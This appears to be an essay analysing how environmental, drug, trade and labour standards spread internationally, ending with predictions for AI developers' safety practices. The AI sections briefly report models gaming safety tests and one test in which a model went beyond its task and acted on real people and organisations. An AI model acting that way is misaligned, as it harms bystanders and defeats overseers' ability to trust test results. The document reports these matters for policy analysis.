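Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) points out that financial auditors and credit-rating agencies commonly work under the same conflict of interest.

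Under Gujarat's rules, an auditor could lose its licence for filing false reports, and no auditing firm could serve the same factory for more than three years in a row. But a proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, while factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. At that price, many auditors evidently weren't taking all the required measurements.

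The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the arrangement for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, and left it unchanged for the rest.

| | Usual arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Unannounced repeat measurements for 20% of readings |
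| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay in the second year |
| Readings that falsely showed compliance | 29% | About 5% |

To find false readings, the researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported soot and dust from boilers at between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit in 73 percent of factories. The engineers found only 19 percent of factories in that range and 59 percent above the limit. Random day-to-day variation in pollution would not put so many of the auditors' readings just under the limit.

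Some auditing firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported more honestly under the new one. Changing who hired and checked the firms therefore made a large difference, without any need to find more honest firms.

The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely readings vary. Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

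The dirtiest factories probably responded most because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, about a tenth of the factories had their utilities cut off at least once. An honest report put a factory at risk of penalties because the regulator could act on it.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus helped. The results come from one Indian state and may not hold elsewhere. Still, they suggest that an outside auditor adds little if the company being audited can replace it with a more lenient one, which may be one reason compulsory certification did so little for Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code.

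The experiment is good evidence that poor verification weakens process standards, but it doesn't show that better verification would be enough to enforce them across a border. Gujarat's regulator had the right to enter the factories and could shut them down, whereas a foreign government with equally accurate reports might be unable to act on them.

### The days when nobody measures

Officials can also have reasons to hide pollution. In the United States, many monitors for fine particles in the air run only every sixth day, because this costs about half as much as daily monitoring. The EPA publishes the calendar in advance. Weather doesn't follow a six-day cycle, so the air should on average be equally dirty on monitored and unmonitored days.

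Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to compare particle pollution on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 monitoring sites from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days. It stayed level for the five days the monitor was off and dropped on the sixth, when the monitor was running.

The average gap is small, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. But it was more than 7 percent when the previous month's pollution had exceeded the annual limit, and almost zero when the air had recently been clean. There was no gap near sites with daily monitoring, or near monitors that followed the same six-day schedule but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When officials retired a monitor, the gap in that area closed. It is hard to think of an innocent explanation that fits all of these results.

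Zou doubts that factories did this entirely on their own, especially in places with many polluters, who would have had to coordinate. Local governments had the information and a motive, since a county that fails the limit faces costly rules. They can issue public alerts asking people to drive less and save energy, and were about 10 percent more likely to do so on monitored days. But the alerts explain only part of the pattern. Large gaps were also more common in areas with many makers of wood products, a highly polluting industry that often runs below full capacity and so can easily cut output for a day.

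The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) followed up on these findings using different pollution estimates for 2014 to 2020 and only partly confirmed them.

| Monitoring schedule | Zou: extra pollution on unmonitored days | Inspector General: extra pollution when the site was off |
|---|---|---|
| Every sixth day | 1.6% | Inconclusive |
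| Every third day | Under 0.3%, which could be chance | 9% |
| Every day | No gap | 4% |

Both analyses found dirtier air when some monitors were off, but they differ on which ones. The two columns for daily sites also measure different things. Zou used daily sites as a comparison and looked for a six-day pattern in the air around them, while the EPA Office of Inspector General compared days when the monitors were working with days when they were not. A daily monitor may be off because it broke down or because somebody expected bad air and turned it off. The Inspector General warned of the second possibility but did not accuse any particular site of cheating.

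The gaps may be large enough to change which rules apply. At 173 of the 877 sites that the Inspector General screened individually, the air was worse on average when the monitor was off. When the analysts accounted for the missing pollution, 18 percent of those sites went from meeting the limit to failing it. The EPA agreed to the Inspector General's recommendations to share the calendar less widely and regularly compare its monitor readings with other data, such as satellite measurements.

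### Automatic monitors in China

Chinese city officials used to have more direct control over the pollution levels they reported, and they under-reported them until the central government introduced automatic monitoring, according to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022). Cities made the change on different dates. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared readings from just before and just after each city's change. Reported levels of coarse particles rose by 35 percent immediately and stayed higher.

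The air is unlikely to have become a third dirtier on the day each city switched. The new instruments might have given higher readings for technical reasons, but a change of equipment would not easily explain why the gap was larger in poorer cities, as Greenstone and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the study. Online searches for face masks and air filters increased, which suggests that residents believed the new figures.

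The American and Chinese findings suggest that process standards are hard to enforce across borders. If local officials mislead their own national government, a foreign government has little reason to trust them more. Automatic instruments can help, but China's central government had the authority to install them, and a foreign government might lack it.

### How Volkswagen's cars passed the test

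Companies can cheat on product standards too. For official emissions tests, a laboratory puts a car on rollers and runs it through a fixed sequence of speeds. Volkswagen installed software in some diesel cars to detect this procedure. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and weakened them on the road. There, the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog, than the law allowed. Volkswagen sold such cars in the United States from the 2009 model year and later admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

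Zou notes the resemblance to American air monitoring, where pollution also fell while it was being measured. Both tests were predictable. A car's emissions are also harder to verify than the cadmium in a cable, because software can detect a laboratory test and change how the car runs, while the cable's cadmium content stays the same.

Researchers uncovered the cheating by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid a team at West Virginia University to measure how clean American diesel cars were in ordinary driving. The team rented or borrowed three cars, two of them Volkswagens, fitted portable instruments to the exhausts, and drove the cars on public roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within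 the limit on the road.

After the researchers published their results in 2014, California's regulator and the EPA began to investigate. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to update their software, but further tests in California found that they still exceeded emissions limits. The company admitted the deception in September 2015 because the regulators would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

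The advantage of a product standard is that outsiders can check the results. The researchers could test Volkswagen's cars without the company's permission or even its knowledge, and regulators could repeat the tests because the cars were still on the road. A product standard does not guarantee honest results, however, since regulators had missed the cheating for about six years.

Outsiders cannot rent a factory and run it without the owner's knowledge. They can sometimes sample the air or water beyond the fence, but they may not be able to tell which factory the pollution came from. The satellite data that Zou used cover squares ten kilometres wide, so they can show that the air over a town gets worse when the monitor is off, but they cannot distinguish one chimney's pollution from another's.

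## Exceptions: process rules that spread and product rules that did not

American inspectors regularly examine drug factories in India and China. The United States can't force factory owners to admit the inspectors, but it can block drugs from those who refuse, so nearly all owners cooperate. Rules on drug manufacturing are process standards that a government enforces outside its territory. Exceptions like this one help separate the effects of the four usual obstacles (indifferent buyers, local harm, difficult verification and no power to exclude goods), because some of the obstacles are absent and others remain.

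### Inspectors in foreign drug factories

Good manufacturing practice rules cover how drug companies clean equipment, check ingredients, train staff and record each step of production. Since 1962, American law has treated a drug as adulterated if the factory broke these rules, even if nobody can find anything wrong with the drug itself. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can refuse entry to adulterated drugs, so it can block an import because of how it was made.

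Regulators need to know how a factory makes a drug because testing the finished product would not be enough. If one vial in a thousand is contaminated, testing 20 vials from a batch detects the contamination only about 2 percent of the time (1 − 0.999²⁰). Testing every vial would leave none to sell, because the test destroys them.

A foreign factory has to register with the FDA before it ships drugs to the United States. When a company applies to sell a new drug, it names the factories that will make the drug, and the FDA may inspect them before deciding. The FDA inspects again later, more often at factories it considers risky. The inspectors watch production, read the records of individual batches, and compare the raw data on laboratory computers with the results the company reported. At the end they give the managers a written list of problems.

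If the company doesn't fix serious problems, the FDA can withhold approval of new drugs from that factory and put it on an import alert, which lets border officials detain its products without testing them. Since 2012, a drug has also counted as adulterated if its factory delayed or refused an inspection.

The European Union also puts pressure on the exporting country's government. Since 2013, it has required each shipment of active ingredients for medicines to come with that government's written confirmation that the factory meets standards equivalent to Europe's and that officials inspect it regularly. The EU waives this for a few countries whose whole regulatory system it has judged equivalent. Exporters can therefore lose their European sales if their own government lacks credible rules and inspectors.

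Regulators also share inspection work. The United States and the EU accept many of each other's inspections, and more than 50 authorities belong to a scheme that trains inspectors and checks that applicants' inspectorates are good enough before admitting them.

China rewrote its drug-manufacturing rules in 2010 along European lines, and India issued stricter ones that began to apply in 2024. India did so only partly because of exports. In 2022 about 70 children died in the Gambia after taking contaminated cough syrup, which investigators traced to an Indian company that was not making it for a market with strict inspections. Foreign inspectors had raised standards in the Indian factories that supplied America and Europe, but the country's other factories could carry on much as before, just as Canadian car factories once built cleaner cars for export than for Canadians.

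Inspection has also failed in factories that do supply strict markets. The Indian company Ranbaxy pleaded guilty in 2013 to American charges over substandard drugs and false statements to the FDA, and agreed to pay $500 million. An employee had exposed the fraud, although the FDA had inspected the company's factories for years. The FDA traditionally gave foreign factories weeks of notice but usually inspected American ones unannounced. In 2025 it said it would make more surprise inspections abroad.

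A country is also less able to keep out goods it depends on. The FDA sometimes lets in particular drugs from a factory under an import alert because patients would otherwise go without them.

### Accepting another country's test data

Before a company can sell a pesticide or a new chemical, it usually has to give regulators the results of safety tests, many of them on animals. In the 1970s American officials discovered that Industrial Bio-Test, a large private laboratory, had fabricated results. The United States responded with rules on good laboratory practice, covering how a laboratory plans a study, keeps its records and checks its own work. In 1981 members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, agreed to accept one another's test data if the laboratory followed a common version of these rules and used standard test methods.

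The system relies on national inspectors. A laboratory applies to join its own government's monitoring programme. Inspectors visit every few years, check equipment and staff records, and trace the numbers in some finished study reports back to the original notes. A company can then send a study from that laboratory to regulators in any participating country, who must accept the data but may decide for themselves whether the chemical is safe. A regulator with doubts can ask the laboratory's government to audit the study. Teams of foreign inspectors periodically evaluate each national programme so that governments can check whether the others' inspections are thorough.

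Suppose an animal study costs $1 million and a company wants to sell a pesticide in five countries. If each country required a study from a laboratory it had inspected itself, the company might pay $5 million. With mutual acceptance it pays $1 million, but only if it chooses a laboratory in the system. The OECD has estimated the total savings at over €300 million a year.

This gives other governments a reason to join. India, Brazil, South Africa and several other countries outside the OECD have done so, partly because their laboratories could not otherwise compete for work from international companies. A new country usually agrees first to accept the members' data, and the members accept its data once its monitoring programme passes an evaluation.

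Here the market does push a process standard upward, because the customer is buying evidence, and evidence from a badly run laboratory is worth little. As with drugs, a breach damages the product itself. These cases show that governments can verify production abroad when they have the power to exclude goods and a strong reason to use it, but they show less about rules that leave the product unchanged.

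### Tuna, shrimp and the limits of trade law

Drug rules cause few trade disputes because the importing country is protecting its own patients. Governments have had more trouble excluding goods when the production process does not affect the product.

In 1990 the United States banned tuna from Mexico because Mexican boats killed too many dolphins in their nets. A panel set up under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization (WTO), ruled against the ban in 1991. It reasoned that a country may apply its product rules to imported tuna, but that how a boat treats dolphins does not affect tuna as a product. The agreement allows exceptions to protect animals, but the panel held that these did not cover animals outside the importing country's jurisdiction. Another panel ruled against American tuna bans in 1994. The member governments never adopted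 either report, so neither was binding, but both made such bans look legally risky.

The WTO's appeal judges were more permissive in a dispute about shrimp. The United States required its own trawlers to fit their nets with a device that lets sea turtles escape, and banned shrimp from countries without a similar requirement. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the judges accepted that a rule about how foreigners catch shrimp could qualify as conservation of natural resources. They still ruled against the United States, because it had insisted that other countries adopt essentially its own programme and had negotiated seriously with only some of them. The United States kept the law, but agreed to accept other methods that protected turtles equally well and offered to negotiate more widely. In 2001 the judges upheld the revised policy.

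A government can therefore exclude goods because of how they were made if it has an aim that trade law recognises, treats countries even-handedly and leaves them some choice of method. Labour rules remain harder to defend. *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights* (Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash, 2009) points out that the exceptions mention goods made by prisoners but not other violations of workers' rights. The EU's carbon border charge will be a much larger test of how far a government can go. It has applied to imports such as steel and cement since January 2026, and importers are due to start buying certificates for that year's emissions in February 2027.

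The U.S. turtle rule changed foreign law. Thailand began to require turtle excluder devices on shrimp trawlers in 1996, the year the U.S. import ban first threatened its exports, even though it also joined the WTO complaint against the ban. Inspectors can check the devices in port, but crews can tie them shut at sea, so adopting the rule did not guarantee that turtles escaped.

### How Europe's threat to ban fur worked

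In 1991 the European Community passed a regulation against leg-hold traps, whose jaws hold an animal by the leg until the trapper returns, even though a pelt looks the same whichever trap caught the animal. The regulation banned the use of these traps in Europe. It also barred imports of fur from certain species if the exporting country allowed the traps, unless that country's trapping methods met international humane standards, which did not yet exist. According to *Furs, traps and Europe*, the import ban was the contentious part, because Canada and the United States, the two major exporters, wanted to keep using the traps.

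The regulation avoided part of the verification problem by having officials assess countries instead of pelts, since a customs officer can't tell how a trapper caught a lynx. Officials in Brussels can read Canada's trapping laws, and fur from an approved country needs only a certificate from its authorities.

The European Commission kept postponing the import ban. The Independent's *The cruel trade that Europe won't ban* reported that the Commission never applied it for fear of a trade war with Canada, the United States and Russia. The tuna reports also gave the Commission reason to expect that it would lose a legal challenge. It negotiated instead, and in 1997 reached an agreement with Canada and Russia covering 19 species. The parties promised to test traps, certify those that met humane standards, and ban the rest within an agreed period.

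Canada still used steel-jawed leg-hold traps to hold five species, including wolves and coyotes, and promised to phase them out within three years if Europe accepted the deal. The binding treaty has been in force in Canada since June 1999, according to the Government of Canada's *Agreement on international humane trapping standards* (2022). Russia promised to ban the traps by the end of 1999 if other countries helped to pay for replacements, and otherwise within four years of the agreement taking effect, according to a European Parliament summary. Russia did not ratify the agreement until 2008.

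The United States accepted very similar standards in 1998, but in a weaker form. The *International Agreement in the form of an Agreed Minute* (1998) describes the result as an understanding and leaves each side to carry it out through its own procedures. American states regulate most trapping, so the federal government could not easily have promised more.

Princen (1999), in *The California Effect in the EC's External Relations*, counts the trap ban as a success "to some extent". That seems right, because Europe obtained rules on traps in three countries but settled for much less than the ban it had asked for. It obtained those rules by threatening to use a power it never used and might not legally have had.

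The EU also did little to bind itself to the new trapping standards. According to the European Commission's *Humane trapping standards*, the Commission proposed a law in 2004 to apply them throughout the EU, but the European Parliament rejected it and the Commission withdrew it in 2012. EU countries remain responsible for implementing the standards.

### Why the hormone ban did not change American beef

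Europe did carry out its threat against beef. Since 1989 it has barred meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, arguing that residues might harm consumers. The rule regulates what farmers do, but Europe enforces it on the meat and justifies it on food-safety grounds, so it works largely as a product standard. In theory, it should therefore have had a better chance of spreading than the rule on traps, but the United States and Canada still allow the hormones.

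Trade law does not explain the difference, because the beef ban also lost at the WTO. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges found that Europe had not based the ban on a proper assessment of the risks. Europe kept it anyway, and in 1999 arbitrators let the United States impose extra tariffs on $116.8 million worth of European goods a year. Governments of large, rich markets can sometimes keep excluding goods after losing a case, if they are willing to accept tariffs on their exports.

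Trade law is only one of Princen's conditions for a California effect, and the others explain the difference better. Vogel and Kagan summarise these as the relative size of the market with the stricter rules, whether public interest groups in both countries want similar rules, and the cost of the change to the exporting country.

For trappers, new traps cost little compared with losing a market as important as Europe. Most American feedlot cattle get hormones, which make them grow faster on less feed, and Americans eat most of the beef. An American ban on hormones would have made nearly all of the industry's beef more expensive to produce in order to recover a small share of its sales. Campaigners against hormones also never gained as much political support in the United States as in Europe.

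American exporters could also raise some cattle without hormones for Europe. The US Department of Agriculture runs a programme that approves farms and tracks such cattle to slaughter. In 2009 the United States and the EU agreed on a duty-free quota for hormone-free beef, which made this option more attractive. The exporters faced the same choice as the car maker, between producing one version and producing two. Keeping separate herds cost much less than giving up hormones in every herd, so the exporters who complied had no reason to want the same rule at home.

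*Trading Up in the Transatlantic Relationship* (Princen 2004), the published version of Princen's argument, compares beef with a different success, the EU's 1995 data protection directive. The directive restricted transfers of personal data to countries that did not protect it adequately. It concerned how companies handled information, so it was closer to a process standard than the beef ban is. Canada passed a privacy law for businesses in 2000. That year the United States set up a scheme that let companies receive European data if they promised to follow a set of privacy principles, but it did not pass a general privacy law. The EU's highest court struck down the scheme in 2015, largely because of American government surveillance.

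There are too few cases to tell how much each of Princen's conditions matters, and he doesn't claim to separate their effects. The beef case shows that the power to exclude imports is not enough to make a rule spread, even when the rule is enforced on the product. It also suggests that the cost of compliance matters more than whether lawyers call a rule a product or a process standard.

### Labour rights and the countries one sells to

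Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash looked for a similar influence on workers' rights, where governments seldom threaten to exclude goods. They studied 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002, checking for 37 kinds of violation of the rights to form unions, bargain collectively and strike, and giving more weight to serious violations. Each country received one score for its laws, from 0 to 28.5, and another for its practices, from 0 to 27.5. Higher scores mean better protection.

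They then gave each country an average of the scores of the countries it exported to, weighted by how much it exported to each. For instance, a country that sends half its exports to a country scoring 26 and half to one scoring 20 has an average of 23. If it later sends two-thirds to the stricter country, its average rises to 24.

| Difference in a country's own score for each extra point in its customers' average | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
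|---|---|---|---|
| Labour laws | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Labour practices | 0.08 (could be chance) | 0.07 (could be chance) | 0.13 |

The estimates for laws are moderately large, since that score typically varies by only 2.3 points. Total trade and foreign investment were not significantly related to labour laws. Countries in trade agreements with enforceable human rights conditions tended to have better laws, but not better practices.

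We would expect this gap between law and practice if foreigners can check laws more easily than practice. Anyone can read a statute that allows strikes, but finding out whether a factory sacks union organisers takes an investigation. The fur regulation relied on the same difference and has the same weakness, because a government can satisfy foreign critics by passing a law and then neglect to enforce it.

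These results don't establish that trade caused the better laws. Most of the variation is between countries, and those that sell mainly to Europe may differ from the rest in unmeasured ways. In comparisons of each country only with itself over time, the relationship was significant only without controls for income and population. Average labour standards in the sample also declined slightly over the period, so any upward pull from customers was too weak to offset the downward pressures.

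Cambodia provides more direct evidence. From 1999 to 2004 the United States let it export more clothing in return for enforcing its own labour laws, and monitors from the International Labour Organization visited the factories. The reward was valuable because textiles and clothing made up about 80 percent of Cambodia's export earnings. Greenhill and colleagues cite studies that found good, though incomplete, protection of workers' rights there. The combination of this reward and independent inspection appears to have changed conditions in factories as well as the law.

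### Do compliant factories get more orders?

Greenhill and colleagues suspect that much of the influence on labour rights comes from importing companies that fear bad publicity about their suppliers. If so, factories that treat workers better should win more business. Distelhorst and Locke tested this in *Does Compliance Pay?* (2018), using records from an agent that finds factories in developing countries for retailers based mostly in North America and Western Europe.

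The agent's auditors graded each factory from A to D on criteria such as wages, working hours, safety and pollution, and showed the grades to buyers. In 2012, factories graded A or B, which counted as compliant, received an average of $4.1 million in orders, compared with $2.5 million for the others. But the compliant factories were also larger, delivered on time more often and made better goods, any of which could have attracted the orders.

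Distelhorst and Locke therefore compared each factory with itself as its grade changed between 2009 and 2012. In 2,447 factories, becoming compliant was associated with about 4 percent more orders (margin of error 1 to 7 percent), or roughly $110,000 a year. In a larger sample, when they allowed each factory its own growth trend, the estimate was similar but could have been due to chance.

The increase was clear only for clothing. Estimates for furniture, toys and cookware were smaller and not statistically significant. Campaigners had targeted clothing companies over sweatshops for decades and paid much less attention to the other industries. This suggests that importers respond to the risk of a scandal rather than out of a broader concern for workers.

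The value of a 4 percent gain depends on whether buyers order more goods or pay higher prices, and the records don't show which. A factory with $1 million in orders and a 2 percent profit margin earns $20,000. Selling 4 percent more goods at the same price would add only $800 to its profit, while a 4 percent price increase would add $40,000. An extra $40,000 might pay for better conditions, but $800 almost certainly would not. More than three-quarters of the factories were still non-compliant in 2012, so most of them evidently either could not meet the standard or did not find the reward worth the cost.

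Customers can also influence producers of bulk goods. Vogel and Kagan cite research by George Hoberg and his colleagues on Canadian paper mills, which installed expensive dioxin controls after European governments and consumers demanded paper made without chlorine. British Columbia also tightened its rules. The pressure came from organised demand in an important export market, which most factory rules lack.

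### Comparing the mechanisms

Fur and shrimp are the most informative exceptions. The trap used to catch the animal or the net used to catch the shrimp does not change the product, and most buyers probably never asked about either. Foreign governments still changed their rules once they faced losing a market. A process standard can therefore spread despite buyers' indifference if a large market can credibly threaten to exclude the goods. It can also spread when the harm is local to the exporting country, as with fur, where the animals were trapped in Canada and the pressure came from Europeans who cared about them.

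Verification seems to matter more for what happens after the law changes. Outsiders who can see only the statute get a new statute, but not necessarily new practice. Practice is more likely to follow where inspectors enter the factory or laboratory, as they do for medicines and safety tests and did in Cambodia, although Ranbaxy shows how a company can deceive them. The cost of the change also limits what even a strong threat can achieve, which is the most plausible reason that Europe got Canada to change course on traps but not the United States on beef.

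These cases are well known, and researchers chose several of them because something unusual happened, so we can't use them to estimate how often such threats succeed. In the table, "local" harm is harm that stays mainly where production takes place.

| Rule | Exclusion possible | Buyers care | Harm local | Process verifiable | What spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug manufacturing | Yes | Yes | No, it reaches patients abroad | Yes, by inspecting factories | Rules widely; practice mainly in factories that supply strict markets |
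| Laboratory practice | Yes, regulators can reject the data | Yes | No, bad data mislead regulators abroad | Yes, by national inspectors whom other countries evaluate | Rules and inspection |
| Turtle devices on shrimp boats | Yes, after the United States changed how it applied the law | Few | No, turtles migrate | In port, but hardly at sea | Rules in exporting countries |
| Leg-hold traps | Threatened, but legally doubtful | Some | Yes | The law, but hardly the trapping | A treaty with Canada and Russia; a weaker understanding with the United States |
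| Labour rights in general | Rarely | Some importers | Yes | The law more than the practice | Laws more than practices |
| Cambodian clothing factories | Extra access as a reward | Some importers | Yes | Yes, by outside monitors | Better enforcement of existing law |
| Retailers' codes for suppliers | Only by refusing to place orders | Mainly in clothing | Yes | Partly, by short audits | A small reward; most factories still fail |
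| Hormone-treated beef | Yes, at the price of American tariffs | More in Europe than in America | No, if the hormones harm consumers | Partly, by tracking cattle from approved farms | Separate herds for export, but no change in American law |

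## What the evidence predicts for AI developers' safety practices

AI companies' safety practices include both product and process standards. A model's refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent is a property of the product, while the security of the computers that store the model is part of how the company works. Much of what regulators ask for falls under three practices: misuse safeguards in a released model, testing before release, and security and oversight inside the company. The four mechanisms suggest that these practices will spread differently, but a model differs from a car or a tonne of steel in ways that change some of the predictions.

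### What customers notice and outsiders can check

Misuse safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and adding separate programs, called filters, that block dangerous questions or answers. Customers mostly notice these safeguards when they get in the way, such as when a filter blocks a biologist's legitimate work. Steel buyers don't care whether the furnace is clean, but some buyers of a model may prefer fewer safeguards. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In a reply to a critic, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he lists strong biological safeguards among the company's commercially costly choices.

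A government can ban the sale of AI models that lack safeguards, and anyone who buys access to a model can test its safeguards by asking for something dangerous. A ban is harder to enforce against models that people can download and alter.

Pre-release testing checks, for example, whether a model could help with a cyberattack or tries to evade supervision. Customers cannot tell from using a model how thoroughly its developer tested it. A government can demand the test results before it allows a sale, as many do for pesticides, but pesticide regulators can rely on standard test methods. According to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A model may score well only because training taught it to game the test.

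Security inside the company includes protecting a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief who copies them can run the model. Oversight includes monitoring the models that staff use and limiting how those models are used to build the next ones. Customers don't see these practices, and outsiders can usually check them only with the company's permission. A government could still make them a condition of sale, as the United States does with hygiene in foreign drug factories.

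The safety practice closest to a product inspection has spread furthest so far. In a June progress report, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described assessing a single model at its public release as the current standard. METR considered periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for detecting misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The theory would predict that single-model assessments spread further than company-wide ones, although they are also easier to do.

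### One training run for every market

A steelmaker can run a clean furnace in one country and a dirty one in another, but the developer of a leading model usually pays for one very expensive training run and sells the result in many countries. A rule about training can therefore change the product sold in countries that never adopted the rule. Whether it does depends on how selling one version everywhere compares with making two, which is the same choice a car maker faces.

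Suppose a developer has 10 million subscribers in countries with lax rules. A large, strict market forbids training on papers that explain how to make viruses more dangerous, and leaving them out makes the model slightly worse at biology in general. Selling this model in the lax countries would reduce the developer's profit by $15 per subscriber a year, or $150 million in total. A second training run that includes the papers would cost $1 billion a year, spread over the model's commercial life.

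Suppose the strict market instead requires a filter on the same topics. The filter also costs $15 a subscriber, but the developer can switch it off by country for $5 million a year.

| Rule in the strict market | Yearly cost of following it in lax markets too | Yearly cost of a second version | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the papers out of training | $150 million | $1 billion | Strict model everywhere |
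| Filter questions and answers | $150 million | $5 million | Filter only in the strict market |

The two rules address the same danger and cost the same in the lax markets, but the production rule spreads while the rule about the finished product stays local, the reverse of the usual pattern. Developers already detach filters from models for other reasons. For example, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes it as standard to test models' hacking abilities without the safeguards on the released versions.

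The argument is weaker if the two versions can share most of their training. If the developer could add the missing biology at the end for $40 million, it would make two models, because that is less than $150 million. Rules on the early, expensive stages of training should therefore spread more easily than rules on the later stages, when developers typically teach a model to refuse requests.

The developer could also leave the strict market. If it earned only $100 million a year there, leaving would cost less than either selling the strict model everywhere or training a second one, so a small country probably could not spread a training rule this way. To spread, the rule must also apply to every model sold in the market, wherever the developer trained it. A law that covers only training done within the country works like an ordinary factory rule, and the developer can escape it by training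 elsewhere.

Testing is a mixed case. If a strict market requires $20 million worth of tests, the developer pays for them once and the results apply to the same model everywhere, so it saves nothing by skipping the tests for other countries. But it may gain a good deal by starting to sell in those countries before it has the results it needs to sell in the strict market.

### From the 2022 forecast to current law

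In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung made the first detailed attempt to apply Bradford's theory to AI. They studied the European Commission's proposed AI Act and expected companies to follow European rules in some of the products they sold worldwide. One reason was the cost of "early forking", their term for changing a basic feature early in development and then maintaining two sets of technology.

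They were most confident about products that the proposal classed as high-risk, such as medical devices and some systems for managing workers. High-risk products made up an estimated 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market. They expected less influence where markets are more regional, as with systems that assess creditworthiness. They thought the requirements most likely to spread included risk management and record-keeping, which govern how a company works, so they expected some process rules that were tied to a product to spread.

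The EU's proposed AI Act did not class foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots, as high-risk. Siegmann and Anderljung thought lawmakers might add rules for these models, and lawmakers did. The Act passed in 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It thus makes some internal security a condition of selling in Europe. But these duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market, so a model that only its staff use may largely escape them. This gap matters more now than in 2022 because developers use their models to speed up their own research.

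American law has changed too. Siegmann and Anderljung doubted that the United States would regulate more strictly than the EU, but suggested Californian AI rules might influence federal ones. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have written into law the idea that developers should have a safety framework, a document explaining how they manage serious risks.

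As with cars, the states' influence depends on Congress. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic gave Congress a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei later conceded that the company could have handled this better. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Amodei argued in November 2026 that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas.

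### Harm far from the regulator

Factory smoke mostly affects people who live nearby and can complain to their own government. An AI failure may affect people anywhere and can happen before the developer has sold anything. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but had left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute said no harm resulted.

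The evidence on factories is mixed. Neumayer expected governments to be especially slow to regulate cross-border harm, but they tightened limits on power-station smoke more often than limits on factory discharges, perhaps because neighbouring governments could bargain for tighter limits. The EU can bargain over AI because developers want to sell there, but a small country with no AI industry has little to offer or withhold, even though it can be just as exposed to a failure.

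### Three predictions

The predictions below assume that a practice is costly enough for a company to care about.

| Practice | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse safeguards in a released model | Safeguards that depend on early training spread to every market; filters required in only one market vary by country | A developer keeps a costly filter on for years where no law requires it, while rivals there sell without one |
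| Testing before release | Tests required by one large market cover the same model everywhere, but only that market waits for the results | Developers routinely hold back worldwide releases until one market's tests are complete |
| Security and oversight inside the company | Practices stay uneven, or weaken under competition, unless a law or agreement binds the main rivals | Competing developers adopt costly practices, outsiders confirm them, and the companies keep them even when rivals do not |

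Anthropic's biological safeguards don't fit the prediction about filters well. Amodei attributes them to worrying results in trials of whether models could help people make biological weapons, and to attempts at misuse the company had blocked. He doesn't mention any market that would have excluded Anthropic's models without the safeguards. A developer may keep a filter on everywhere because a disaster abroad would ruin its reputation and expose it to lawsuits at home. After Bhopal, the chemical industry had a similar reason to care about accidents in distant plants.

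### A promise withdrawn and a training run delayed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the old version matched each level of capability with the safeguards it would require. Anthropic had also promised to pause development if it could not keep risk acceptable. In February 2026 it released a third version, which dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. This version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), puts recommendations for the whole industry in a separate chapter and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

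This looks much like the prisoner's dilemma that Scharpf described, with companies in place of governments. A developer that pauses alone bears the whole loss while its rivals catch up. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions of the policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

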